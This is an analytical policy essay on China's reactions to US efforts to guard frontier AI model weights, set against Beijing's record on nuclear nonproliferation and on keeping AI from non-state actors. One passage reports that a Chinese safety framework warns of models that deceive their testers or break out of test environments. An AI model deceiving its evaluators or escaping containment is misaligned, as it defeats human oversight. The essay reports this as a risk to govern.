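The analogy could also understate Beijing's reaction. Chinese companies were only months behind in 2026, with or without distillation, so they had a limited amount to lose. If a later American model could automate AI research, being unable to copy it would hurt China far more, and Beijing might react more strongly to efforts to secure that model's weights than it did to the advisory.

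The case also doesn't show how much the stated purpose affected Beijing's response. The agencies complained about a rival catching up, and Beijing objected. Nobody has published the same advisory citing terrorism as the reason, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Beijing replied more mildly to a milder American text, the San Francisco Declaration. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that the signatories said they would work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose serious risks to national security. The technologies include software and knowledge, a description broad enough to cover model weights.

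Helberg, who had defended the Manhattan Project proposal in 2024, hosted the meeting as an under secretary of state. The declaration does not name China, but the omission can't have concealed much. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, gives the declaration's definition of sensitive technologies. They are those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. A terrorist group could be a hostile actor, but terrorists rarely seek economic leverage. On the same day, the Commerce Department released its rule against renting large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

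Mao Ning replied the next day that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groupings. She called the groupings 小圈子, "little circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). In August her colleague Lin Jian had similarly opposed "forcing countries to take sides" on AI, after reports that Washington planned to warn its partners against joining incompatible initiatives. China had a grouping of its own to promote, since 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai the month before to set up a new AI organisation headquartered there, according to Sajid's *China says nations free to choose AI models* (2026).

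In the reported remarks, Mao objected to the choice of members but not to the pledge to stop theft, and she did not threaten countermeasures. That might be because the declaration accused no Chinese company. It might also be because Xi was due to meet Trump in Shenzhen within days, and neither government wanted to spoil the meeting.

### Acts in reply to acts

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, added several Chinese companies to its list of alleged "Chinese military companies". China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Department of War’s Inclusion*. Two weeks later the ministry went further and put ten American entities on a list that restricts exports to them. China also took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement.

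At a press conference on 25 June, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that it had acted to protect national security, to fulfil "international obligations such as non-proliferation", and in response to the American list. Chinese officials evidently know from their own practice that one trade restriction can have both a nonproliferation purpose and a competitive one, so they have good reason to suspect that American restrictions also have both.

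The public record for 2026 shows replies becoming sharper as the American step became more concrete:

| American step | Beijing's words | Beijing's threat or action |
|---|---|---|
| Western press describes AI as a contest (June) | Rejects "contest and rivalry" | None |
| Pentagon lists Chinese companies (June) | "Strong dissatisfaction" | Restrictions on 10 entities and measures against 46 companies |
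| Officials threaten sanctions over distillation (July) | "AI hegemonism" | "All necessary measures" if the harm is substantive |
| Agencies accuse named companies (September) | Hegemony, monopoly, pretext | Countermeasures if action follows |
| Ten countries pledge to stop theft (November) | No "exclusive groupings" | None in the reply |

Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and summits may have softened some of the replies. Still, the table suggests that China reserves its more substantial responses for steps that materially harm it. Talk of a lead does Chinese companies little direct harm, but American chip controls, which began on a large scale in October 2022, keep them from buying the best hardware. The controls came before *Situational Awareness*, the Commission's proposal and the Genesis Mission, so Beijing had had two years to form a view of American intentions when those texts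 appeared.

The strong words in the September reply are also less informative than they look, because the Commerce Ministry uses similar ones about other restrictions. When the United States added semiconductor, biotechnology, aerospace and logistics companies to a trade blacklist in September 2025, a measure unrelated to AI theft, the ministry accused it of bullying "under the pretext" of protecting international order and national security (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*). If Beijing calls so many American restrictions pretexts, its calling one more a pretext is weak evidence of whether a different justification would have persuaded it.

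### Is China racing to AGI?

Public evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI is thin. Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. He contrasts an American "model-centred road", which concentrates money and chips on ever more capable models, with a Chinese approach of treating AI as general infrastructure. He says Beijing builds computing networks, opens up factories and public services to AI, and expects general abilities to accumulate through use. He cites policies including a January 2026 action plan for AI in manufacturing. He admits that this approach is hard to coordinate and may bring breakthroughs more slowly.

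Lu is probably right about the emphasis, but he may overstate the silence about AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, which is the standard Chinese term for AGI but can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots. Lu was also writing for a centre that does research for Chinese ministries, in a collection meant to encourage cooperation with Americans, so he had some reason to play down a race.

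The armed forces provide some evidence on the other side. Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly told the military to adopt AI faster, as it is supposed to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. He says both countries are spending huge sums on military AI and neither will give way, even though China says it won't join an arms race. Qi is describing a determined military competition, but this doesn't show that China expects one AI system to decide the outcome, an expectation that would justify a crash programme for AGI.

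The American accusations about distillation could also support either reading. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, those companies are following American models closely. That is a cheap way to keep up but a poor way to reach AGI first, as Bessent seemed to say. Still, a company could use what it had copied to speed up its own research, and a secret government project would not have to rely on distillation. Ministry statements and scholars' essays would be unlikely to reveal such a project if it existed.

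There is better evidence of a drive for self-reliance. Mao credited China's progress in AI to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" when she answered the September advisory, and the Commerce Ministry had made the same point in July. CGAIG describes countries such as China building their own computing power, data and models to protect themselves from outside uncertainty. The state has also spent large sums on self-reliance, but its investment in semiconductors goes back to at least 2014, and its plan to lead the world in AI to 2017. American talk of AGI came later, so it can't have caused those decisions, though it may have helped sustain the spending. Chip controls are a more obvious reason to make chips at home.

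It is harder to judge whether Chinese laboratories have become more secretive. Official policy supports openness. The Commerce Ministry praises open-source models, and the plan that China released at the World AI Conference in July 2026 calls for more sharing of them. If the government thought that AGI would decide the balance of power and that Chinese companies might reach it first, it would have good reason to stop them from publishing their best weights. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, still release models, though they could be keeping stronger ones, or the methods behind them, to themselves.

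## How has Beijing read nuclear nonproliferation since 1963?

Beijing's complaint in the AI dispute, that other countries want a monopoly, is one it also made in 1963 about a treaty limiting nuclear tests, a year before it had a bomb of its own. It has since joined the main nuclear treaties and voted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but it still says that some countries use nonproliferation to hold others back.

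Two simple explanations of this record lead to different expectations about AI. China may object to nonproliferation only until it has the technology itself. Or it may accept rules that keep weapons from non-state actors, but object when some states appoint themselves to police others.

### The test ban and the first Chinese bomb

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests, which are harder for a country with no experience of building bombs. Within a week the Chinese government had denounced the treaty as a "dirty fraud" by which the three powers hoped to consolidate their nuclear monopoly, according to Taiwan Today. It argued that a ban on testing alone left those powers free to keep making, storing and using the weapons.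 Taiwan's government was hostile to Beijing, so this account may be biased, but Beijing itself used much the same language a year later.

Chinese leaders had some reason to think the treaty was aimed at them. The Soviet Union had promised in 1957 to give China a sample bomb and the data for making one, then broke off the arrangement in 1959. Declassified American records show that President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader would help stop China from getting a bomb, or accept American action to stop it. Nothing came of this, but Beijing was at least partly right to suspect a measure presented as good for everyone.

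The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed a conference of heads of government to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. In the text in Peking Review (1963), China asks all countries not to use, export, import, manufacture or test them. So even in 1963 China said it was willing to ban the spread of nuclear weapons as part of a ban that applied to everyone. China risked little by making the offer, since none of the nuclear powers was likely to accept it.

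China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. That day the Chinese Government (1964) said that the American nuclear threat had forced it to build the weapon, and that it would not have needed to if others had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. It again called the test ban "a big fraud". The government still gives this account. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper (an official statement of policy) from China's State Council Information Office (2025), says that China had to develop nuclear weapons partly to "break the existing nuclear monopoly". Sixty years of similar wording is good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 1963.

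### Joining the Nonproliferation Treaty

China kept objecting after it got the bomb in 1964, which suggests that having the bomb was not enough to change its mind. In June 1966 the party newspaper said that China would not join the test ban under any circumstances or attend any disarmament conference, according to an Associated Press report in Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban*.

Two years later, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear power. China could therefore have joined and kept its weapons, but it stayed out until 1992.

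There were other reasons for the delay. The Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. As Beijing opened to foreign trade, it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and agreed to some inspections in 1988. France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the NPT, announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one outside. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. But China did join a treaty that openly allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, so inequality alone can't have been enough to keep it out for good.

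China's conduct before 1992 was worse than its statements suggest. In 1963 it proposed banning exports of nuclear weapons, but American officials concluded that it had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

China has been more cooperative since 1992. In 1996 it became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after the United States, though neither has ratified it. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring into force a protocol giving the agency's inspectors wider access, according to its own report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). It has submitted 30 civilian and research facilities for the agency's safeguards.

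China now supports the rule that other countries should not acquire nuclear weapons, which is much easier for a country that already has them, but it is less willing to accept limits on its own arsenal. It refuses three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its force is far smaller than theirs. In October 2026 it was one of seven countries to vote against a Japanese-led resolution calling on nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament duties, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

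### One word in Resolution 1540

A better test of China's view of rules about terrorists came in 2004. In September 2003, President George W. Bush had asked the UN Security Council for a resolution making the spread of weapons of mass destruction a crime. The proposal concerned non-state actors, whom the existing treaties, which bind states, largely left out.

American officials needed China's agreement because China could veto Resolution 1540. Early drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent dangerous shipments "and if necessary interdict" them, which could have meant stopping ships at sea. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, records that China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed. The draft instead asked states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Beijing said it was worried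 about whether intercepting suspect ships was legal, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*.

The American ambassador, John Negroponte, was reluctant to confirm the trade. When reporters asked whether Washington had dropped interdiction in exchange for China's acceptance, he replied, "Well, look - any other questions?", according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004). He had already said that nothing in the draft would prevent the United States from continuing to intercept shipments under existing law. China had therefore changed what the Security Council endorsed without changing American naval practice.

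The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure related materials, and to control its borders and exports. The resolution is legally binding, but each government writes its own laws to carry it out. At the Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said that states should pursue the resolution's goals by peaceful means and protect the right of developing countries to share technology that has both civilian and military uses.

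China also did some of what it had voted for. The resolution gave governments six months to report on their progress, and the Chinese Government's *Letter dated 4 October 2004 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2004) enclosed China's report more than three weeks before the deadline. China has since co-hosted four courses for Asian and Pacific officials who carry out the resolution. Neither the report nor the courses show how well China enforces its own export laws.

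### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The word that China removed referred to what the Proliferation Security Initiative was already doing. Bush had announced the initiative in May 2003 as a loose coalition of countries that intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. On the day of the vote the American representative invited all states to join, but China never has.

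According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, China objected to the word "interdiction" because it was wary of the initiative. The initiative differs from Resolution 1540 mainly in who enforces it. The Chinese government polices people in China under the resolution, while under the initiative other governments might stop a ship traveling to or from China that they find suspicious.

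In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port. They found none of the chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise.

But China doesn't object to all inspections. It declared its chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and, by the end of 2024, had received 701 on-site inspections, according to the white paper. In 2009 it also voted for Security Council Resolution 1874, which called on states to inspect suspicious ships going to or from North Korea, with the flag state's consent if they were on the high seas. China had helped write the rules in both cases, and it had a veto in the Security Council. It seems to object much more to having no say over the inspectors than to being inspected.

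### The complaint moves from bombs to exports

In 2021 China turned its position on peaceful technology into a UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (Resolution 76/234). The resolution expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, calls for nonproliferation arrangements to be open to all states, and urges governments not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. It is not binding and does not specify which restrictions are incompatible.

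The resolution was less hostile to nonproliferation than its opponents might have feared. It says that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, but also that nobody should misuse it for proliferation. The draft of Resolution 1540 that the United States introduced in March 2004 has almost the same sentence. China and the United States could therefore endorse the same principle while disagreeing about which exports it protects.

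The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to its voting record. The white paper describes this as broad support, although fewer than half of the 163 countries taking part voted yes. Russia, Pakistan and Syria were among the co-sponsors, and the United States voted against the resolution in committee, as Huang reported for the South China Morning Post.

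The white paper of November 2025 accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation. It also uses the phrase "small yard with high fences", which American officials had used for strict controls on a short list of technologies. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry added that nobody should use nonproliferation as a tool for "decoupling", or cutting economic ties. Yet both documents support Resolution 1540 and efforts to keep sensitive materials from non-state actors.

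The white paper is China's first on arms control to cover technology controls and AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which compared it with those of 1995 and 2005. Its section on AI is about military uses. It says that people must keep control of weapons and that China will not join an AI arms race. It opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" and promises measures against the risk of proliferation. It doesn't mention model weights or say whose acquisition of AI would count as proliferation.

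The nearest thing to a Chinese position on weight security is in the white paper's section on the internet, where the government says that countries have the right to protect their information systems and important data from "threats, interference, attacks, theft and destruction". It was probably thinking of foreign attacks on China, but the same principle would give Beijing little ground to object if Americans encrypted files in an American data centre.

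### Which explanation fits?

Neither explanation accounts for the whole record:

| What China did | Accepts nonproliferation once it has the technology | Accepts rules on non-state actors but resists policing by other states |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the test ban in 1963 | Fits | Says little, since the treaty concerned states |
| Stayed outside the NPT until 1992 | Does not fit, since China had the bomb | Says little |
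| Joined the NPT in 1992 | Fits, but after a long delay | Says little about why it joined a treaty for states |
| Voted for Resolution 1540 in 2004 | Fits | Fits |
| Refused to join the Proliferation Security Initiative | Does not fit | Fits |
| Voted for inspections of North Korean cargo in 2009 | Fits | Fits only if action through the Security Council is acceptable |
| Sponsored Resolution 76/234 in 2021 | Fits if the worry is technology that China lacks | Fits, since some states were restricting others |

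Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative make the most useful comparison. The same American president proposed both within a year, to stop the spread of the same weapons. China had the bomb throughout, so the difference in who enforces the two measures can explain why it supported the resolution but not the initiative, while possession can't. The comparison is imperfect because the initiative also targets shipments between states, including North Korea, China's ally, and China might have disliked it for that reason alone.

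Whether China possesses a technology is still a better explanation of its complaints. Its objections did not end as soon as it had the bomb, but Beijing now talks of a nuclear monopoly mainly when explaining its past, and its present complaints are about export controls. China depends on foreign suppliers for some of the technology those controls cover, most obviously the best AI chips. It probably accepts a nonproliferation rule most easily when the rule places little burden on it and leaves enforcement to Beijing or to a body in which it has a say.

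### What this would mean for AI

If Beijing's view depends mainly on whether China has the technology itself, Beijing is likely to call the guarding of American weights an attempt at monopoly while American models are clearly better, and to lose interest in that complaint as Chinese laboratories catch up. Chinese models are only months behind, so that could happen fairly soon, though complaints about chips would last longer. But China kept the bomb once it had it, whereas a Chinese laboratory that matches this year's best model may be behind again by the spring.

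A country that comes to favour nonproliferation because it owns the technology can be expected to start guarding that technology too. Yet China's companies still publish many of their best weights. Beijing may not consider those models dangerous enough to withhold, or it may think the influence gained by publishing them matters more than keeping them secret.

If Beijing cares most about who does the policing, China might accept an agreement that made each government responsible for keeping dangerous weights from terrorists and criminals on its own territory. It would resist letting an American-led group inspect Chinese laboratories or intercept chips on their way to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to enriched uranium and proposes tracking them, which Beijing would find more acceptable if an international body kept the records. Beijing would have little reason to object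 to an American laboratory securing its own weights, since Resolution 1540 already requires every state to account for, secure and physically protect dangerous materials.

One could argue that the resolution already covers some weights. It applies to equipment and technology that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, if a treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list includes them. A government could add a model with advanced weapons knowledge to its list, then argue that it had a duty to keep the weights from non-state actors. Other governments would not have to agree, and the drafters in 2004 were not thinking of AI models.

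Rivals have also helped each other with security before. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security in 2016. According to the Foreign Ministry's 2026 report, the two governments have since organised more than 300 exchanges and events through it, with over 12,000 participants. Both countries would lose if someone stole Chinese plutonium, or model weights that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. But an American engineer who taught a Chinese laboratory to guard its weights would also be helping it guard its commercial secrets.

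### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Border controls are much less useful for weights than for plutonium, because a file is easy to copy and can cross a border without a ship. Enforcing a rule against the spread of weights would require monitoring networks, data centres or chips inside other countries. That is more intrusive than searching cargo, so China might object more strongly to policing by other states for AI than it did in 2004.

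Nuclear agreements can also separate peaceful uses from weapons, at least roughly. A country can buy power-station fuel that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Model weights often can't be divided this way, because knowledge that helps to design a vaccine may also help to design a pathogen, and anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. A company could keep the weights and offer supervised access to its model, but Chinese users would then depend on an American supplier, and that dependence is much of what Beijing complains about.

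China might give up more under a rule against publishing dangerous model weights than it did under earlier nonproliferation rules. The NPT let it keep its bombs, and Resolution 1540 stopped no Chinese company from selling anything that Beijing wanted it to sell. A rule on weights might fall most heavily on Chinese developers, because they publish so many of the leading open models. China could support keeping dangerous weights from terrorists and still think the rule was a way to hurt its companies. But while most useful models are free to download, the charge that nonproliferation protects a monopoly is less convincing than it was in 1963, when only four countries had the bomb. It would be most convincing for the few models that American companies withhold.

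The term "non-state actor" is also harder to apply to AI. Resolution 1540 defines one as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". With nuclear weapons, the line between state and non-state actors was fairly clear because only governments had built them, but private companies build the leading AI models. An agreement copied from the resolution would first have to settle which companies may lawfully hold dangerous weights, and Beijing and Washington would probably each want to make that choice for themselves.

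## How has Beijing answered proposals to keep AI from non-state actors?

Beijing agrees that terrorists and criminals should not be able to misuse AI. It has said so in its documents since 2023, and in 2004 it voted for Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. But it has not publicly endorsed the American proposal of May 2026 to stop such groups from obtaining the most powerful AI models. The two governments have since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure requires anyone to guard model weights.

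### Geneva, 2024

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

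The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so its account may lean towards the American side. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gives a warmer account in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the English edition of the centre's June essays. He calls the Geneva talks a "cautious but meaningful step" and says the two sides discussed risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", which could easily include export controls.

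The Geneva talks are only indirect evidence about nonproliferation, because the Americans were mainly worried about AI that its own developers could not control. Addressing that worry might mean restraining developers, including Chinese ones, and a government that was behind could well suspect that the purpose was to keep it behind. Keeping a finished model from terrorists need not slow anyone's research. Beijing did accept one limit six months later, when Xi Jinping and Biden agreed in Peru that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit applied equally to both countries, and China gave up little by accepting it.

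Americans also suspect China of setting traps. The Los Angeles Times describes a belief in Washington that Beijing goes into negotiations claiming to be behind and wins concessions that Americans later regret. Remler doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as its officials claimed.

### One interview, two purposes

Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both capitals. On 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the Chinese were willing to talk because "we are in the lead", and doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, reporting for Anadolu Agency).

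According to a Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, he went further and said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. He said it would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and "roll those out to the world".

A country can consistently want to stay ahead of China and want China's help against terrorists, and Bessent may have thought that the US lead gave him the leverage to get that help. But Chinese officials who might have liked to help write the protocol had now heard that Washington expected to write it and export it.

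Beijing gave its own account on 19 May, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the subject. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. He said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, should work together to develop and govern the technology for everyone's benefit. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Xinhua report on People's Daily Online, includes no other remarks by him. *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes Guo as confirming what Bessent had said. In the reported remarks, he confirmed the dialogue but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

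He may have left them out because there was no protocol yet to confirm. Bessent had said only that the two sides were going to set one up. Beijing may also have agreed privately but preferred general language in public, or it may not have wanted to repeat Bessent's words just after he had boasted about being ahead. The statement gives no reason to favour any of these explanations over the others.

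### Misuse and possession

Beijing raised the misuse of AI by non-state actors more than two years before Bessent's interview. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, seven months before Geneva, calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups. The same three groups appear in the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, two months after the interview. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also quotes Xi's speech there, in which he urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Because the July list closely resembles the one from 2023, it probably continues China's own policy and owes little to Bessent.

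The Chinese texts are about what such groups do with AI, whereas Bessent was talking about whether they can get the models at all. A government can fight misuse by making companies check who their users are, refuse dangerous requests and label AI-generated content. To keep a criminal gang from getting a model, it has to prevent anyone from stealing or publishing the weights. Taken literally, Bessent's version would restrict China's open-weight developers much more. Beijing has not given this as its reason for avoiding his wording, though it would be a sensible one.

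China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee on cybersecurity, treats the theft of model weights and the misuse of AI by terrorists as separate problems. The first version, in September 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second, a year later, named extremists and terrorists as people who might exploit such knowledge. The 2024 version also listed the theft of a model's parameters as a risk, but mainly because it could infringe intellectual property and leak business secrets.

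The committee has since released version 3.0. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it warns of models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is not legally binding. The binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Zhao points out that it may be unclear whether a developer who only releases weights is offering a service, and that the developer can do little about the copies once people have downloaded them. So Chinese law may be weakest on the release of weights, the area where Bessent's proposal would require the most.

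### Six essays from Tsinghua

CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), the most detailed Chinese discussion of non-state actors, came out two months before Bessent spoke. It collects essays by six Chinese scholars, following talks in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Scholars writing for a centre that works for Chinese ministries can say things that officials can't, but their views are unlikely to be very different from those of officials.

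All six think the danger is real, though they make modest claims about what has happened so far. Sun Chenghao describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental. His examples mostly concern propaganda and recruitment, such as the AI-generated newsreader used to announce the Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in 2024. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, concentrates on weapons. She cites a RAND report of December 2025 in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But she notes that the research mostly describes what could happen, and that evidence of non-state actors doing such things is still at an early stage.

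Lu Chuanying of Tongji University worries that terrorists' misuse of AI could intensify the rivalry between states. Such terrorists are hard to trace or punish, and other people bear the damage they cause. He expects frightened governments to speed up their own AI programmes and relax their rules to stay ahead of one another. Most of his colleagues hope instead that the threat will bring states together.

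Lu, Sun and Xiao are all willing to restrict open-weight models. Lu suggests a binding convention, based on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, that would set minimum standards for the security review of open models and include a fund to help poorer countries. Sun says governments should first hold their own open-source companies responsible for the models they release. Xiao dislikes the choice between "open" and "closed", partly because closed models concentrate power in a few giant companies. She would let developers publish general abilities freely but restrict models with a demonstrated ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She would also have developers delay releasing weights while safety research is immature.

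These proposals would heavily burden Chinese companies, so they are better evidence of sincerity than complaints about American policy. The Chinese government has not adopted them, and its Commerce Ministry still praises open-source models.

Sun also writes that American export controls, including the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, mostly serve to win a technological competition, but to some extent keep powerful models from unverified users. (He gives the rule's threshold as 10²⁸ computing operations, but it was 10²⁶.) He nevertheless proposes placing powerful models and key equipment under multilateral export controls, and borrowing an American programme for approving trusted customers.

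Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, describes China's domestic measures. He lists model theft (unauthorised access to weights or architecture) among the ways non-state actors might abuse AI. His remedies include restricting who can use high-risk models and limiting their deployment. China has no single AI law, so he relies on statutes on data, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on companies' own efforts. Eighteen companies have disclosed how they were carrying out safety commitments published by an industry alliance.

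Li's definition of non-state actors includes companies, universities and charities. He also writes that non-state actors can hardly be expected to use advanced AI responsibly, but he can't mean the companies, since he relies on them for much of the enforcement. The term is awkward, in Bessent's wording too, because private companies build the leading models. The Chinese habit of listing terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs avoids this problem, but it leaves each government to decide who is an extremist.

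### Safety, security and securitisation

In her essay on how perceptions differ, Xiao says she thinks governments broadly agree that disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term dangers, that weapons of mass destruction are a less likely but far worse danger, and that humans must stay in control. They still disagree about whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effects on the whole system.

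Xiao says little more about the distinction between judging by intentions and judging by effects, but it matters for model weights. Officials who judge by intentions will worry about who has a model, and may count a Chinese laboratory as a danger however carefully it behaves. Those who judge by effects will look at what the model can do and how well its owner guards it, whichever country the owner is in, which is much closer to a pure nonproliferation argument. Xiao doesn't assign either view to a particular country.

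She connects the disagreement with a change of vocabulary. Chinese has one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security", so when she reports that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, she has to add the English names to distinguish them. Elsewhere she translates "AI security" as 安全化, or "securitisation", which means turning a subject into a matter of national security. She says countries may reasonably put national security first but should define the real threats narrowly, because a loose definition leaves less room for cooperation.

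The phrase "weight security" could have the same problem. An American engineer takes it to mean encryption and access controls, but a Chinese reader who shares Xiao's suspicion might think another subject is being made part of the contest with China. Even so, Xiao thinks work against non-state actors could help build trust between governments that have little of it.

### Can the two countries contain the risk?

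Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, argues in an essay that cooperation between China and the United States is necessary but far from sufficient to keep AI from terrorists. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists by controlling scarce materials, making each state responsible for the people and companies on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He argues that AI spreads too easily and is too commercial to control in the same way. If only China and the United States tightened their rules, terrorists would use models from elsewhere.

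He still sees some advantages in starting with the two countries. They face the same threats, the subject is fairly technical and less ideological than most, and neither would have to limit the other's AI development. He recommends reviving the official dialogue, agreeing on red lines for the most dangerous uses, and then taking the results to the United Nations.

Zheng's essay and one by Qi Haotian of Peking University first appeared in English in January 2026, in a collection on the Brookings website. Both replied to Chan, an American, who proposed in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the Chinese and American governments agree on common guidelines for deploying models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency lines of communication. The emergency lines would help if a terrorist group made an attack look as if it came from either country. Michael O'Hanlon,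 also of Brookings, supported the ideas but doubted that they would be enough while the great powers were preparing to use the same technologies against each other.

Qi agreed with Chan that cooperation was possible and wanted it to begin with small, specific steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards on models' chemical and biological outputs. He said cooperation was not a concession to a rival. But he wanted governments to strengthen institutions and technical safeguards "rather than imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion", and warned that a narrow focus on restriction could make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. His objection is a moderate version of Beijing's old complaint about nuclear monopolies.

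The two versions of Zheng's essay differ on an important point. In the English one, the aim is to restrict non-state actors' *access* to the most dangerous AI capabilities and to "enabling inputs", which would presumably include chips. In the Chinese one, published two months later, the aim is to restrict the most dangerous and uncontrollable *ways of using* AI. An editor or translator may have changed the emphasis, though the difference could also be deliberate, with one message for Americans and another for the Chinese public. One doctoral researcher's wording is weak evidence of any official position, but the Chinese version matches the government's preference for talking about misuse.

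None of the proposals in the Brookings collection is about protecting weights. Chan's guidelines concern how a model behaves in use, and would not restrain someone who had stolen a copy. The scholars may have thought theft too sensitive to discuss, given how often Washington accuses China of it.

### New York and Washington

By September the dialogue announced in May had still not met. Xiao wrote on 3 September that misuse by non-state actors offered "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". She suggested that the two governments begin by addressing cyberattacks and biological misuse, perhaps by drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. She criticised Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which let the Americans choose the subjects.

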